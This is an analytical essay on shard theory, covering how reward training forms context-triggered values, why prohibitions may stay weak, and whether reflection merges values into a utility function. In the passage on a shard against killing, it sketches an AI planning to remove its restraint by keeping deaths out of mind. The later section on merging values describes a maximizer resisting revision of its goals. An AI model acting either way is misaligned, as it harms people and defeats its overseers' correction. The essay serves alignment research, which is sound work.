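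One commenter on Turner's essay granted that Turner had dealt with the optimizer's curse, but objected that a slightly stronger candy shard might still make the agent suddenly favour a plan to kill all humans and take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes will occur as the strengths of shards vary, and called them a key source of danger. He added that many changes in strength have no such effect, and that he would like to know which do. In the kitchen example, the woman stays at the sink as the tidiness shard gets stronger, until its activation passes 2/3 and she changes the lock.

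Turner doesn't claim that agents made of shards are mild. He says that a superintelligence that mainly values paperclips, doesn't care about people and optimizes the whole future hard would kill everyone. When another commenter suggested that his agents are distinctive because their plans stay close to some ordinary starting point, he disagreed, because he thinks they might consider some "crazy impressive plans".

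Whether the woman finds plan B depends partly on how she searches. If she plans as Turner's program does, one small improvement at a time, she starts from doing nothing and adds the dishes in the sink one by one until she reaches 5. To reach plan B, she would have to add changing the lock, which cleans no dishes, and going round the building, which cleans none until she brings the dishes back and washes them. No single step improves the plan, so she stops at plan A. A planner that can propose all the steps together will find plan B at once. Relying on small steps to keep an agent moderate therefore means relying on a weakness in its planning, and in Turner's sketch the plan the agent carries out may itself be to run a different, more powerful search.

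The search matters less if the shard bids for plans according to how closely they resemble past washing-up. A better planner may find even more typical ways of washing up, but it won't find that changing the lock is typical. A bizarre plan could still score highly because a learned sense of resemblance is imperfect, like Pope's classifier that would give its highest score to nonsense. Turner's reply works well here, because the agent would have to look for high scores as such to find that plan, and a habit of washing up gives it no reason to.

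### Thinking about the kitchen from the office

So far, the shard has been active only when the woman is standing in her kitchen. But a context can also be something the agent is thinking about, so the trigger limits the shard less than it seems to.

A commenter defending shard theory under Turner's essay explained how a diamond shard might promote getting diamonds. The shard receives input from concepts such as "shiny", "clear" and "expensive". When the agent considers robbing a jewellery store, the idea of jewellery activates many of the same concepts, and these activate the diamond shard, though less strongly than the sight of a diamond would. The shard then makes the agent more likely to continue that train of thought. If the robbery looks better than expected, the brain immediately strengthens the connections that led to the idea, before the agent obtains any diamonds.

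Weak activation may be enough for a shard to promote an outcome. Suppose the woman thinks of her kitchen while at the office, which activates her tidiness shard to degree 0.2, and the shard bids on each plan in proportion to the number of clean dishes it would produce. Plan A then scores 1 and plan B scores 10. If no other active shard bids on these plans, she will start planning at her desk to take over the kitchen. If the thought also brings her housemates to mind, the shard for getting on with them lowers plan B's score by 30, and she gives the plan up.

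The housemates may not come to mind. A commenter who criticised shard theory gave the example of a man who bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He has a shard that opposes anything to do with spiders, but he never pictures the house in detail and has no experience of such bets. The shard therefore stays inactive, and he learns about the spiders only when he wakes up with one on his nose. The defender of shard theory replied that the concept of a spider is enough to activate the shard, whether the man sees, remembers or imagines one, but conceded that he has to think of spiders at some point.

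The spider shard in this example would have held the man back if it had activated. Context-triggering can leave restraining values inactive, as well as ambitious ones. Turner quotes a related warning from Charles Foster that an influence trained in one context won't necessarily activate in another where its designers would want it. An agent that imagines its goals vividly but the side effects dimly could promote those goals with little opposition from its other values.

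If thinking about something activates a shard, and the shard bids to keep thinking about it, the activation may sustain itself. The critic imagined value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with plenty of cake, a grandmother who never disciplines him, and nothing to remind him of school. The critic argued that the boy could still get his work done by making hard work an explicit goal, watching for distractions and finding ways to avoid them. In the critic's view, a separate planner has by then taken over from the shards. The defender answered that some shard must have bid to adopt the goal and must keep bidding to hold it in mind. On either account, the boy's own thoughts can supply the context that his surroundings lack. If the defender is right, the boy works for as long as the thought of working holds his attention, and distractions like the cake compete for it.

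## How reinforcement makes some values plan ahead

A baby who grabs juice whenever she sees it fails all four tests of promotion, but Pope and Turner think reinforcement can turn her grabbing into planning. Turner describes the steps in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* and explains why he doubts that a prohibition can develop the same way. If he is right about both, training by reward favours values that promote outcomes, even though it starts from reflexes.

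### How the juice-shard extends itself

The baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of her. Later, she is facing away from some nearby juice, happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers her habit of drinking. The sugar then strengthens turning towards juice as well as drinking it. On another day the juice is further off, and she wanders until she is close enough for her existing habits to make her turn and drink. This teaches her to travel to juice when she knows where it is. Eventually, Turner says, she has a planning algorithm that takes in several shards, such as those for juice and for friends, and produces a single plan.

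Turner calls this self-chaining. Each new habit brings the baby to a place where an older habit can lead to a reward, and the reward strengthens both. The shard therefore makes its own future reinforcement more likely, even though it doesn't aim at reinforcement.

The first two habits pass none of the tests. The baby starts to pass them, in a limited way, when she learns to travel. If a chair blocks her usual path, she can crawl round it, because she is heading for where she believes the juice is. This meets a small part of the second test, which asks whether any effective means will do, but crawling is still her only means. By going to the juice, she also creates an occasion for drinking it, as the fourth test requires.

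Once she plans, she can use means that have never brought her juice, such as handing her uncle an empty cup, so she properly passes the second test. She could pass the third by giving up a half-empty pouch now to get a full one later. She passes the first only if the shard supports a plan more strongly when it leads to more juice, and Turner's account leaves that open.

### A shard against killing

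Turner then imagines developers training an AI in realistic situations where it could kill people, and penalizing it whenever it does. He supposes that the training works and gives the AI a strong, widely active shard that amounts to "if going to kill people, then don't". He expects this shard to stay "stubby" because not killing someone requires no earlier steps, unlike getting juice from across a room.

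Under the REINFORCE formula, if the AI holds back, the reward $R$ is 0 and the weights don't change. Turner allows that the shard may strengthen a bit in learners that compare a reward with what they predicted, because an agent that avoids a penalty it expected has done better than it predicted. He thinks people learn this way.

Meanwhile, the AI's other shards keep developing. Suppose one of them favours paperclips, and the AI could make more paperclips if it were free to kill. It could then plan to remove its shard against killing. The AI's world model may predict that more people would die as a result, and this thought activates the shard, which weighs against the plan. But the other shards could favour a version of the plan in which the killing is not salient, so that the shard against killing stays inactive, like the spider shard of the man who never pictured the haunted house in detail.

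The paperclip shard might learn to do this through simple reinforcement, without sophisticated reasoning. If the AI always drops a plan once it thinks about the deaths, only trains of thought in which the deaths don't come up will lead to action and reward.

A simple but strong shard may also be able to resist a new one, because reinforcement is gradual, as Peli Grietzer notes in *peligrietzer's shortform*. When an agent tries an unfamiliar action and gets a high reward, the new shard is still weak, and it will be powerless if the action has direct implications that the agent's existing shards strongly oppose. To test this, he proposes a game that rewards an agent for jumping high. Later in training, the game offers green potions that reduce how high the agent can jump but multiply its reward by enough to make them worth drinking. If the agent left the potions alone, its attachment to jumping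 would have outweighed the extra reward.

Turner recommends giving the AI a shard for protecting, saving or helping people instead of relying on the prohibition. Such a shard can extend itself as the juice-shard does. This makes the value sturdier, but it also changes what the AI values. An AI that promotes saving lives will kill one person to save five unless another of its values stops it, whereas an AI with a shard against killing won't. Developers might not have to change what the AI values to get a sturdier value if Grietzer is right that values about one's own conduct can extend themselves too.

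Turner counts his argument as support for some form of "convergent consequentialism", roughly the hypothesis that agents of many kinds end up choosing actions by their outcomes. He says the argument rests on his current guesses and intuitions, which he doesn't spell out. He also suggests that the argument may partly explain why moral rules seem to last best when their consequences justify them.

One reader's account of growing up fits the remark better than it fits the argument. The reader stopped lying in primary school because people no longer believe a liar, and the rule became "a practically holy commandment". Later the reader added a scientist's ethic of not fooling oneself and some game theory from a summer camp. The prohibition became quite elaborate, but much of what the reader added concerned the consequences of lying. The account is also one person's memory, and the reader didn't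 say how much was due to reward rather than to reading and argument.

### Can a prohibition learn to avoid temptation?

A pseudonymous commenter, tailcalled, thinks the important question is how much the reward depends on what the agent does, and calls this "policy-caused variance". When a baby is near juice, one choice leads to a drink and another doesn't. But an agent can usually stay so far from killing anyone that nobody dies whatever it does, so it sees no difference in reward to learn from. The same can happen with a positive value such as seeking juice. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever she does, and someone in a desert never gets any, so neither learns to seek it. On this view, Turner's contrast between positive values and prohibitions holds only in some environments.

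Another commenter compared the juice-shard with a shard against eating mouldy food. Avoiding mould can take several steps, such as throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. The commenter suggested that an AI working where it could easily kill someone by accident might develop a sophisticated shard against killing. Turner replied that the danger would be a feature of the environment, and that the shard's bids would not systematically lead to more situations in which the shard influenced the AI. He did expect the shard to become more sophisticated, but still felt there was an important difference that he couldn't quite explain.

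Suppose there is juice in the next room, and a baby who goes in will drink it with probability $p$ and get a reward of 1. Going in is then worth $p$ more than staying out. As she gets better at drinking, $p$ rises and she gains more from going in. Now suppose an AI is outside a room where it would kill somebody with probability $q$, for a penalty of 1. Staying out is worth $q$ more than going in. As the AI gets better at holding back, $q$ falls and it gains less from staying out, so a drop in $q$ from 0.2 to 0.001 leaves almost nothing to learn.

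A prohibition can therefore grow to include avoiding temptation, but mainly where it keeps failing. A man who can't trust himself in a bar learns to walk home by another street, which he wouldn't need to do if he found it easy to refuse a drink. An AI that drives lorries on icy roads can never be sure it won't kill someone, so $q$ stays above 0 however careful it is, and it might learn to check its brakes or choose emptier roads.

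By then the AI is promoting an outcome, since it uses whatever means reduce the number of people it kills, including avoiding situations where it might kill someone. But the penalty applied only to deaths that the AI caused, so this training gives it no reason to prevent killings by anyone else.

It also matters whether the developers use a penalty or a reward. Suppose they give the AI 1 point each time it spares someone it could have killed, and nothing if it kills. The difference between the two choices is still 1 point, but going into the room is now worth $1-q$. The AI therefore learns to look for people it could kill so that it can spare them, like the person who makes promises in order to keep them.

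One commenter argued that an agent has a reason to bring about a choice if one of the options is good for it, and to avoid the choice if all of them are bad. The commenter had at first seen no principled difference between rewards and penalties, assuming that only the gap between two options affects which one the agent chooses. Turner replied that this assumption holds only for optimal policies. In a system that has learned from reward, positive rewards strengthen and generalise circuits such as "approach juice", and negative rewards weaken them, so the system's behaviour in new situations can depend on the order of its experiences.

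### The candy shop

Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory includes the thesis that "agentic shards will seize power". An agentic shard has a specific goal that it pursues strategically in all contexts, while other shards may be little more than reflexes. His example is a "be healthy" shard that steers a person away from a candy shop. Her candy shard would have become active inside the shop, but because she never goes in, she eats no candy and that shard isn't reinforced, while the healthy shard continues to be. A "do work" shard can steer someone away from video games in the same way. Chan adds that regularisation, which refers to training techniques that discourage needless complexity in a network, may speed this up by removing circuits the agent no longer uses.

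He illustrates the idea with a toy model. Each shard produces one number, called a logit, and the agent follows shard $i$ with the probability given by the softmax function:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only two shards, healthy and candy, with equal logits, so each decides half the time. If the healthy shard's logit rises by 3 and the candy shard's stays the same, the candy shard decides $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 4.7%, of the time. If the healthy shard's logit rises by another 3, this falls to about 0.25%.

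In this model both shards compete in every situation, whereas context-triggered shards compete only when the situation activates both. At a birthday party with sweets on the table and no reminder of health, the candy shard may be the only one active, in which case it determines every choice. The model also lets only one shard determine each decision, which rules out compromises such as a small bag of sweets.

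The assumption that reinforcement never strengthens the candy shard is harder to defend. At the start the candy shard decides half the time, and presumably the person then eats candy and enjoys it. If we treat the two shards as two actions and train the model with REINFORCE, the expected change in the gap between their logits is proportional to

$$P_h P_c\,(R_h - R_c)$$

where $h$ stands for healthy and $c$ for candy. If eating candy brings more immediate reward than walking past it, the candy shard gains on the healthy one, however strategic the healthy one is.

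The healthy shard has an advantage because it can act earlier. It is active at the street corner, when no sweets are in sight and the candy shard is inactive, so the two never compete in the shop. Chan's argument for the thesis therefore depends on the candy shard being context-triggered, which the toy model leaves out.

The model also depends on the healthy shard's logit continuing to rise. Many algorithms, including the widely used PPO, adjust the network according to how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. A fully expected reward therefore changes nothing, so the healthy shard might stop growing once the agent routinely walks past the shop.

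*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes how the growth can continue anyway. A model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding" or "party", and "wedding" earns more. The first "wedding" earns more than the model's reward estimate, so both its logit and the estimate rise. A later "party" earns less than the estimate and lowers it, so the next "wedding" exceeds the estimate again and its logit rises further. This can go on forever, even though the two rewards stay the same. For the same thing to happen to the healthy shard, the person would have to visit the shop now and then and find it disappointing.

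### Influence inside the agent and power in the world

In Chan's thesis, "power" means influence over the agent's decisions, which is different from control over the world. If a woman's healthy shard determines her route home, she takes a different street but gains no such control. A shard for simple living could dominate all her decisions and lead her to give away her savings. Conversely, the woman whose tidiness shard is based on the number of clean dishes might take over her kitchen even though that shard has no influence on her anywhere else.

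Chan blurs the distinction by saying that agentic shards that "care about gaining power" will end up in charge. The healthy shard doesn't need to care about power in either sense, because it gains influence as a side effect of keeping her away from sweets. The thesis still has some bearing on power in the world. If it is true, the most influential shards will be those that pursue a goal across many situations, and the usual arguments about power-seeking concern agents with such goals.

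Chan accepts only part of the thesis. He thinks that, insofar as shard theory is correct, the agent will on average become more agentic as it becomes more coherent. But he is unsure whether this happens because some shards gain control over the others or because shards merge and reconcile. If the healthy shard took over, the person would stop eating candy, while after a merger she might still eat it on Saturdays. She would plan ahead in both cases, but toward different goals.

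It is also unclear whether shard theory is meant to describe an agent after a more agentic shard has taken control. In a March 2026 forum question, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, the questioner asked whether the theory was only supposed to cover the period before that. The questioner had criticised the theory because such a shard would eventually take control, but then noticed that Chan lists this among the theory's theses. One respondent wrote that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, and that they are not maximizers, but that later systems would by default become maximizers as they grew more intelligent and reflective. The respondent gave no measurements and said to expect the shift at some point.

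### Do learners converge on reasoning about outcomes?

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as cached behaviours, as one would expect from algorithms like REINFORCE, which don't work out the best action afresh each time. If reinforcement only stores responses that worked, it isn't obvious why the baby ever reaches the fourth step, where she plans.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* discusses this problem under the claim that "(naive) consequentialist reasoning might not be convergent in advanced AI". Its author isn't sure exactly what shard theorists mean by this, and so describes two extremes that a trained agent might fall between.

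At one extreme, the agent's habits resemble a forest. The trunk of each tree is an action that immediately earns reward, such as drinking juice. The branches are actions that lead to the trunk, such as turning round or crossing the room. If training strengthens an action in a situation that doesn't yet belong to any tree, the action becomes a new twig. An agent like this does what is sensible at each point without considering where it will end up. It may do something for its own sake that was only a means to reward during training. The author calls this deontology, but the term is loose, because Pettit's pacifist who refuses to fight respects a value, while this agent only has habits.

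At the other extreme, the agent has an elaborate world model and searches for plans with highly favourable results. The author finds it much harder to see how simple reinforcement would produce this. Reinforcement would have to improve the agent's search instead of adding more habits, and also determine which few outcomes the search should aim at. The author thinks people rely too much on arguments that training will produce a policy because that policy would earn more reward. A planner might well earn more than an agent that acts on habit, but training doesn't find every policy that would score well.

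A commenter disagreed and expected advanced AI systems to care about outcomes, among other things. The commenter argued that shards tend to steer towards whatever reinforced them in the past, and do this most effectively if they are sensitive to how the agent's choices lead to it. Such shards would therefore come to rely on the agent's predictions.

This argument is strongest when the way to the reward keeps changing. If someone hides the juice in a new place every day, a baby who can work out where it is will get far more of it than one who goes to yesterday's shelf. If the juice never moves, habit works just as well and takes less thought. So the commenter's argument supports convergence for systems that train on varied and changing tasks, but gives little reason to expect it elsewhere. It also doesn't explain how training would find the planner, which was the author's question.

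Some systems plan ahead because their designers built in a search over possible actions. *Disentangling Shard Theory* tentatively suggests, after only a short look at how MuZero works, that MuZero and EfficientZero, two algorithms that learn a model of their environment, seem to search for actions that they predict will lead to high value. In such a system, reinforcement only has to supply something to search for.

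The author also wonders what would happen to an agent's habits once it planned well. If it cared about a few outcomes closely tied to reward, its older habits might become useless or get in the way, and it might unlearn them. It would then have fewer values, and a small change in one of them could greatly change its behavior.

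## Whether reflection merges the values into one utility function

Reward can change an agent's values by strengthening some and weakening others. A capable agent that understood how its values work could also change them on purpose. Omohundro expected such an agent to turn its goals into a utility function. Turner largely agrees that agents made of shards will do this, but he finds it less alarming than it sounds.

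In a forum discussion, a commenter asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer. The commenter suggested that the shards could work out a compromise, or that one shard or coalition could overpower the rest. Turner replied that many such agents will settle into maximizing expected utility, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". He thinks of a utility function as a measure that an agent makes for its own use, so what goes into it depends on what the agent already cares about.

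### Dogs and diamonds

Turner imagines having two context-triggered values, or "shards". One makes him seek out dogs and look after them in some situations, and the other makes him seek diamonds in different situations. Sometimes one shard interferes with the other. For example, the dog-shard might make him daydream about dogs at work, so that he does worse in life and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds.

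1. The agent's shards sometimes interfere with each other, which leaves it with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had.
2. Both shards favour a policy that avoids this loss.
3. The agent can see this, and has the time and the ability to change how it makes decisions.
4. It will therefore adopt a way of deciding that avoids such losses.
5. Any way of deciding that reliably avoids such losses amounts to maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

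Turner explains the first four steps, setting aside practical problems with self-modification. He doesn't defend the fifth, which is the most contested.

Suppose that interfering shards get him 3 dogs and 3 diamonds, or (3, 3), and that coordination would get him (4, 4). The first policy is dominated, because the second gives him more of both. Now add two other policies, one that yields (6, 1) and one that yields (1, 6). Neither dominates (4, 4), so to choose among the three, he needs to decide how much a dog is worth compared with a diamond. If a dog is worth $w$ diamonds, a policy that yields $d$ dogs and $g$ diamonds has the utility

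$$U = w\,d + g$$

| Policy | Result (dogs, diamonds) | Utility if $w = 1$ | Utility if $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards interfere | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 |
| Shards coordinate | (4, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Mostly dogs | (6, 1) | 7 | 13 |
| Mostly diamonds | (1, 6) | 7 | 8 |

With equal weights he chooses (4, 4), and if a dog counts double he chooses (6, 1). If $w$ is the relative weight of a dog, he chooses (1, 6) when $w$ is below $2/3$, (4, 4) when it is between $2/3$ and $3/2$, and (6, 1) when it is above $3/2$. But (3, 3) scores lower than (4, 4) whenever both weights are positive.

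He can also lose out without daydreaming, if his weights change with the context. Suppose he faces the same four policies on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday he passes a kennel, his dog-shard is the more active of the two, and he chooses (6, 1). On Tuesday he passes a jeweller and chooses (1, 6). Over the two days he gets (7, 7), when he could have had (8, 8) by choosing (4, 4) both times. Each choice looks fine until he adds them up. This loss is the best reason to expect reflection to reduce the effect of context on an agent's values, because an agent that traded dogs for diamonds at a steady rate would avoid it.

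### What fixes the weights

The example doesn't show what that rate should be. An agent with $w = 1$ and an agent with $w = 2$ both avoid dominated policies, but they behave quite differently. So the weights must come from something other than the wish to avoid losses.

The shards might bargain. If each shard could block any change, the diamond-shard would block (6, 1), because it would drop from 3 diamonds' worth of results to 1. The dog-shard would block (1, 6) for the same reason. Both would accept (4, 4). The agent would end up with (6, 1) only if the dog-shard had enough influence over its decisions to push the change through despite the diamond-shard's opposition. The dog-shard could have that influence if reward had strengthened it more often or in more kinds of situation.

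The weights may also depend on when the agent reflects. If Turner reflected on his values in the jeweller's shop, where nothing reminded him of dogs, only the diamond-shard might influence the new utility function. Dogs would then get a weight of zero and he would choose (1, 6). He would have 2 dogs fewer than when his shards were interfering with each other, so the change would be an improvement only by the value that was active. The only protection for an inactive shard is that planning for the years ahead might activate it, in this case by bringing dogs to mind.

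### What the shards would refuse

Turner argues that the merger is limited because the agent chooses its utility function using the shards it already has, and these will bid against any function whose foreseeable results conflict with them. He gives the example of filling half the universe with "dog-squiggles" and the other half with "diamond-squiggles", bizarre objects that only technically count as dogs or diamonds. Someone who cares about dogs in the ordinary way would reject a utility function that he expected to lead to this. Turner concludes that any utility function the agent adopts should "add up to normalcy", or at least depart from it only in ways the agent can't foresee to be bad.

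He also doubts that the agent would make itself coherent everywhere, because it would take a lot of computation to work out what to do in strange situations that it never expects to meet. He thinks it would concentrate on the future it does expect and treat its utility function as a rule of thumb for making good decisions there.

The commenter asked why the agent would stop at a rule of thumb, when an explicit utility function that fully represented both values would stop the shards from ever interfering with each other again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also let the agent merge easily with other agents of the same kind. The commenter called this the best available guess about advanced AI, partly because no other known way of organising an agent's motives looks nearly as stable under reflection, but didn't claim that it was inevitable.

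The commenter accepted Turner's limit but gave three reasons why it might not make the result safe. The first is that shards may make a mistake, since an individual shard needn't be very clever or rational. Turner's limit covers only the results that the agent foresees. If the agent discovers a bad result later, the old shards can bid to revise the utility function, as long as they are still there and the function is still a rule of thumb. But if the agent has rewritten itself to maximize the function, it may have nothing left that objects to the squiggles. It would even have a reason to resist revision, like Omohundro's chess robot.

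The second reason is that the utility function may suit the AI but not people, even if the AI makes no mistake. An agent that cares only about real dogs and real diamonds would see nothing abnormal in a world with plenty of both and no humans. Turner's limit protects the values that the agent has, but not those that training failed to give it or gave it too weakly to affect the merger.

Finally, competition may force agents to become more like maximizers before they are ready, or lead people to build other kinds of AI that are more competitive and riskier. The commenter compared this to humans' difficulty in stopping their own AI arms race. Turner's argument depends on an agent having time to foresee what a utility function would lead to, and an agent under competitive pressure has less time to do so.

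Turner accepts that AI systems can come to plan autonomously over long periods, especially if people train them to. He disputes that theories about single-minded maximizers correctly predict what such systems will do. His objection is reasonable for agents whose shards still decide case by case, but it is weaker for agents whose shards have merged in the way he expects.

### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

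People who write about AI risk often support something like the fifth step by citing "coherence theorems". These are supposed to prove that an agent either acts as if it maximized expected utility or is liable to follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. He counts a strategy as dominated if another strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

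The theorem people cite most often, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible results with their probabilities.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
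- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Dominated strategies don't appear in this theorem. Thornley finds similar gaps in the other candidates. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked Completeness and claimed to derive expected utility from avoiding vulnerabilities alone.

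Completeness requires more than that an agent do something when offered two things, because an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent could have such a gap between (6, 1) and (1, 6), and still have it if the first option improved to (6, 2), in which case no fixed value of $w$ would describe that agent.

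The standard argument against preferential gaps is that somebody could exploit them. Suppose the agent has (6, 1) and swaps it for (1, 6), then swaps that for (5, 1). It had no preference against either swap, but it now has one dog fewer than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up (6, 1), so it refuses (5, 1). He shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which swaps it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices.

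One commenter objected that theorems about exploitation do exist, and proved a small one showing that somebody could keep taking money from an agent with circular preferences, like the customer who paid for one pizza swap after another. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it excludes only circular preferences, and an agent can have gaps in its preferences without going in circles. The two also agreed that coherence arguments alone can't establish that an AI will be dangerous, because someone also has to show that it will have goals. *Let's look for coherence theorems* takes the criticism further. It states the underlying claim more precisely, as "any strategy that doesn't maximize utility could be made strictly better", and sets out to prove that this is false in general.

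### A contract about pizza

Even without a theorem, an agent may still close its gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that it would have a reason to, though Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view. In their example, the two of them share a pizza. Someone occasionally offers them different toppings, and each of them can veto a swap. Their utilities are as follows.

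| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. This can't be indifference, because if they valued anchovy the same as each of the others, they would also have to value mushroom and pepperoni the same, and they both prefer pepperoni.

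Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The contract might be unfair to David if offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni came much more often than offers to replace mushroom with anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If swaps from anchovy to pepperoni would happen twice as often as swaps from mushroom to anchovy, David could give up his veto with probability one half. Both would then be better off, because they would expect to eat as much anchovy as before, less mushroom and more pepperoni.

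Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to complete them. If the dog-shard and the diamond-shard take the places of David and John, this supports Turner's expectation that shards will merge. But in complicated cases many different contracts would improve on the starting point, which Wentworth and Lorell say leaves "a bargaining problem", so their argument doesn't determine the weights either. They present it as an intuitive sketch, and note that it may need changes if the two people expect different offers or learn more as they go.

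Thornley answered in the comments that the pair could get the pepperoni without a contract by following what he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows this rule never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It can choose freely among the rest. If John and David know they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they won't stay with mushroom if they follow the rule. They still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni in other situations.

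Wentworth replied that the rule requires them to know which trades are coming. When someone offers them anchovy, they usually can't tell whether anyone will offer pepperoni later, even if they have thought hard about the future. He suspects the rule works mainly because simple decision trees are a poor model of real environments.

The Caprice Rule would also make Turner's dog-and-diamond agent look more like a maximizer over time. Suppose it knows on Monday that the same four policies will be available on Tuesday. It can start with (6, 1), (1, 6) or (4, 4). But if it starts with (6, 1), it can't choose (1, 6) the next day, because the total of (7, 7) is worse than the (8, 8) it could have had by choosing (4, 4) twice. It can choose (6, 1) again, for a total of (12, 2), or (4, 4), for a total of (10, 5). Monday's choice therefore limits the agent to totals that a maximizer with fixed weights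 could also choose. A maximizer that valued a dog at exactly one and a half diamonds would be content with either total, and one that valued dogs more would choose (12, 2).

Another commenter raised this point against Thornley, suggesting that an agent following the rule would complete its preferences one decision at a time. Thornley agreed that it might, but only after choosing from a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen. More importantly, he conceded that the agent would be indifferent to having its preferential gaps closed, because it wouldn't regard any of the resulting choices as worse. So even if the agent isn't forced to adopt a utility function, its preferences need not prevent this, and training might give it one anyway. This troubled Thornley because he hoped to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

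The fifth step looks like a tendency. An agent that plans ahead under uncertainty and can commit itself often gains by settling on a steady rate of exchange between its values. How far the agent goes in doing this depends on the situations it expects to face, which is close to what Turner said about the rule of thumb.

### A dog in one's care

A complete ranking also needn't be about how many dogs and diamonds there are. Suppose a woman can have four of each, or eight of each if she abandons an old dog in her care. If she cares only about the numbers, eight of each dominates. If she also cares about not abandoning a dog that depends on her, that option is worse in a respect she cares about, so it no longer dominates.

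She can express this as a utility function that adds up dogs and diamonds and subtracts 20 if she abandons the dog. Keeping the dog is then worth 8, and abandoning it is worth $16 - 20 = -4$. This ranking satisfies all four axioms. The claim that she maximizes this function isn't trivial, because we can state the penalty before seeing what she does.

The function still doesn't represent an absolute refusal to abandon the dog. If the (8, 8) option carried a 1% risk that she would have to abandon the dog, its expected utility would be 15.8 and she would take it. Someone who refused even the smallest such risk would violate Continuity, so ordinary expected utility couldn't represent her preferences. The woman whose utility function includes the penalty would also abandon one dog today to avoid abandoning two next year, unless her ranking gave special importance to what she is doing now.

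Coherence requires someone to be consistent about whatever she cares about, which can include her own conduct. So it doesn't turn someone who honours a value into someone who promotes it. Turner's example suggests otherwise only because both of its values concern things one can have more of.

### Turning habits into goals

The agent already wants dogs and diamonds. Many shards are closer to reflexes, though, and a reflex has no goal that the agent could put into a utility function. Thane Ruthenis, whose account of human values builds on shard theory, has proposed a way that reflection might turn reflexes into goals.

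Ruthenis starts by observing that people can change their behaviour faster than shards should allow. Someone who has given money to local causes since childhood may stop after learning about utilitarianism, although any new utilitarian shard would be far too weak to outweigh the old one. A prisoner of a totalitarian state could work out which values the authorities want to see and display them. Ruthenis infers that people have a general-purpose search, an ability to find ways of reaching almost any goal. The search needs a goal, so the agent treats its existing shards as evidence about what that goal should be.

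For example, a man camping in a forest hears crunching sounds at night and is suddenly on guard without knowing why. Later he reflects on it and concludes that the alarm protected him from being ambushed by a predator. Once he has "avoid ambushes" as an explicit goal, he can find new ways to achieve it, such as watching for movement in the grass or choosing a campsite away from a noisy waterfall. He can also teach the idea to his child, or apply it to a fight between government departments.

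Ruthenis thinks the man will then repeat the process. The man treats "avoid ambushes" and "run from fights you can't win" as clues to a broader goal, such as avoiding death. He combines that with making his loved ones happy and gathering resources for his tribe, and arrives at something like human prosperity. He ends up with a single goal that covers everything. Ruthenis calls such an agent a wrapper-mind, because one fixed goal governs all the rest of its thinking.

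Ruthenis also thinks training pushes AI systems in this direction. In a new environment, old heuristics may stop earning reward, while an agent that aimed at whatever the reward measures could work out new ones. Training cannot directly give an agent that aim, but it can favour agents that work out what their own habits seem designed to achieve and then pursue it. He expects the resulting goal to be close to, but not exactly, what the developers rewarded.

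Turner objected that heuristics reflect what happened to earn reward in the past and are not statements about what earns reward. He asked what it would mean for an agent to "achieve" a set of habits. He also doubted that shards lose control to general-purpose search, because he thinks the search probably comes from shards that steer planning.

They also disagreed about safety. Ruthenis thought that a shard for valuing humans would have to match human values perfectly to survive this process. Turner asked why even an imperfect shard of this kind would bid for a plan in which people die. He also objected that Ruthenis relied on what training would select for, without saying how training would change a network step by step. Ruthenis answered that he had tried to reason about those small changes.

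The first step of the forest example convincingly takes the man from a reflex to a goal he can pursue by any effective means. The later steps are weaker. Someone who wants to avoid death and wants his family to be happy can pursue both goals without looking for a third one underlying them. Ruthenis himself says there are often several valid ways to interpret a shard. A man who panics at spiders might decide that he dislikes spiders, or that he has a phobia to get rid of. A person brought up with moral habits might treat them as binding rules, or as rough guides to making people happy.

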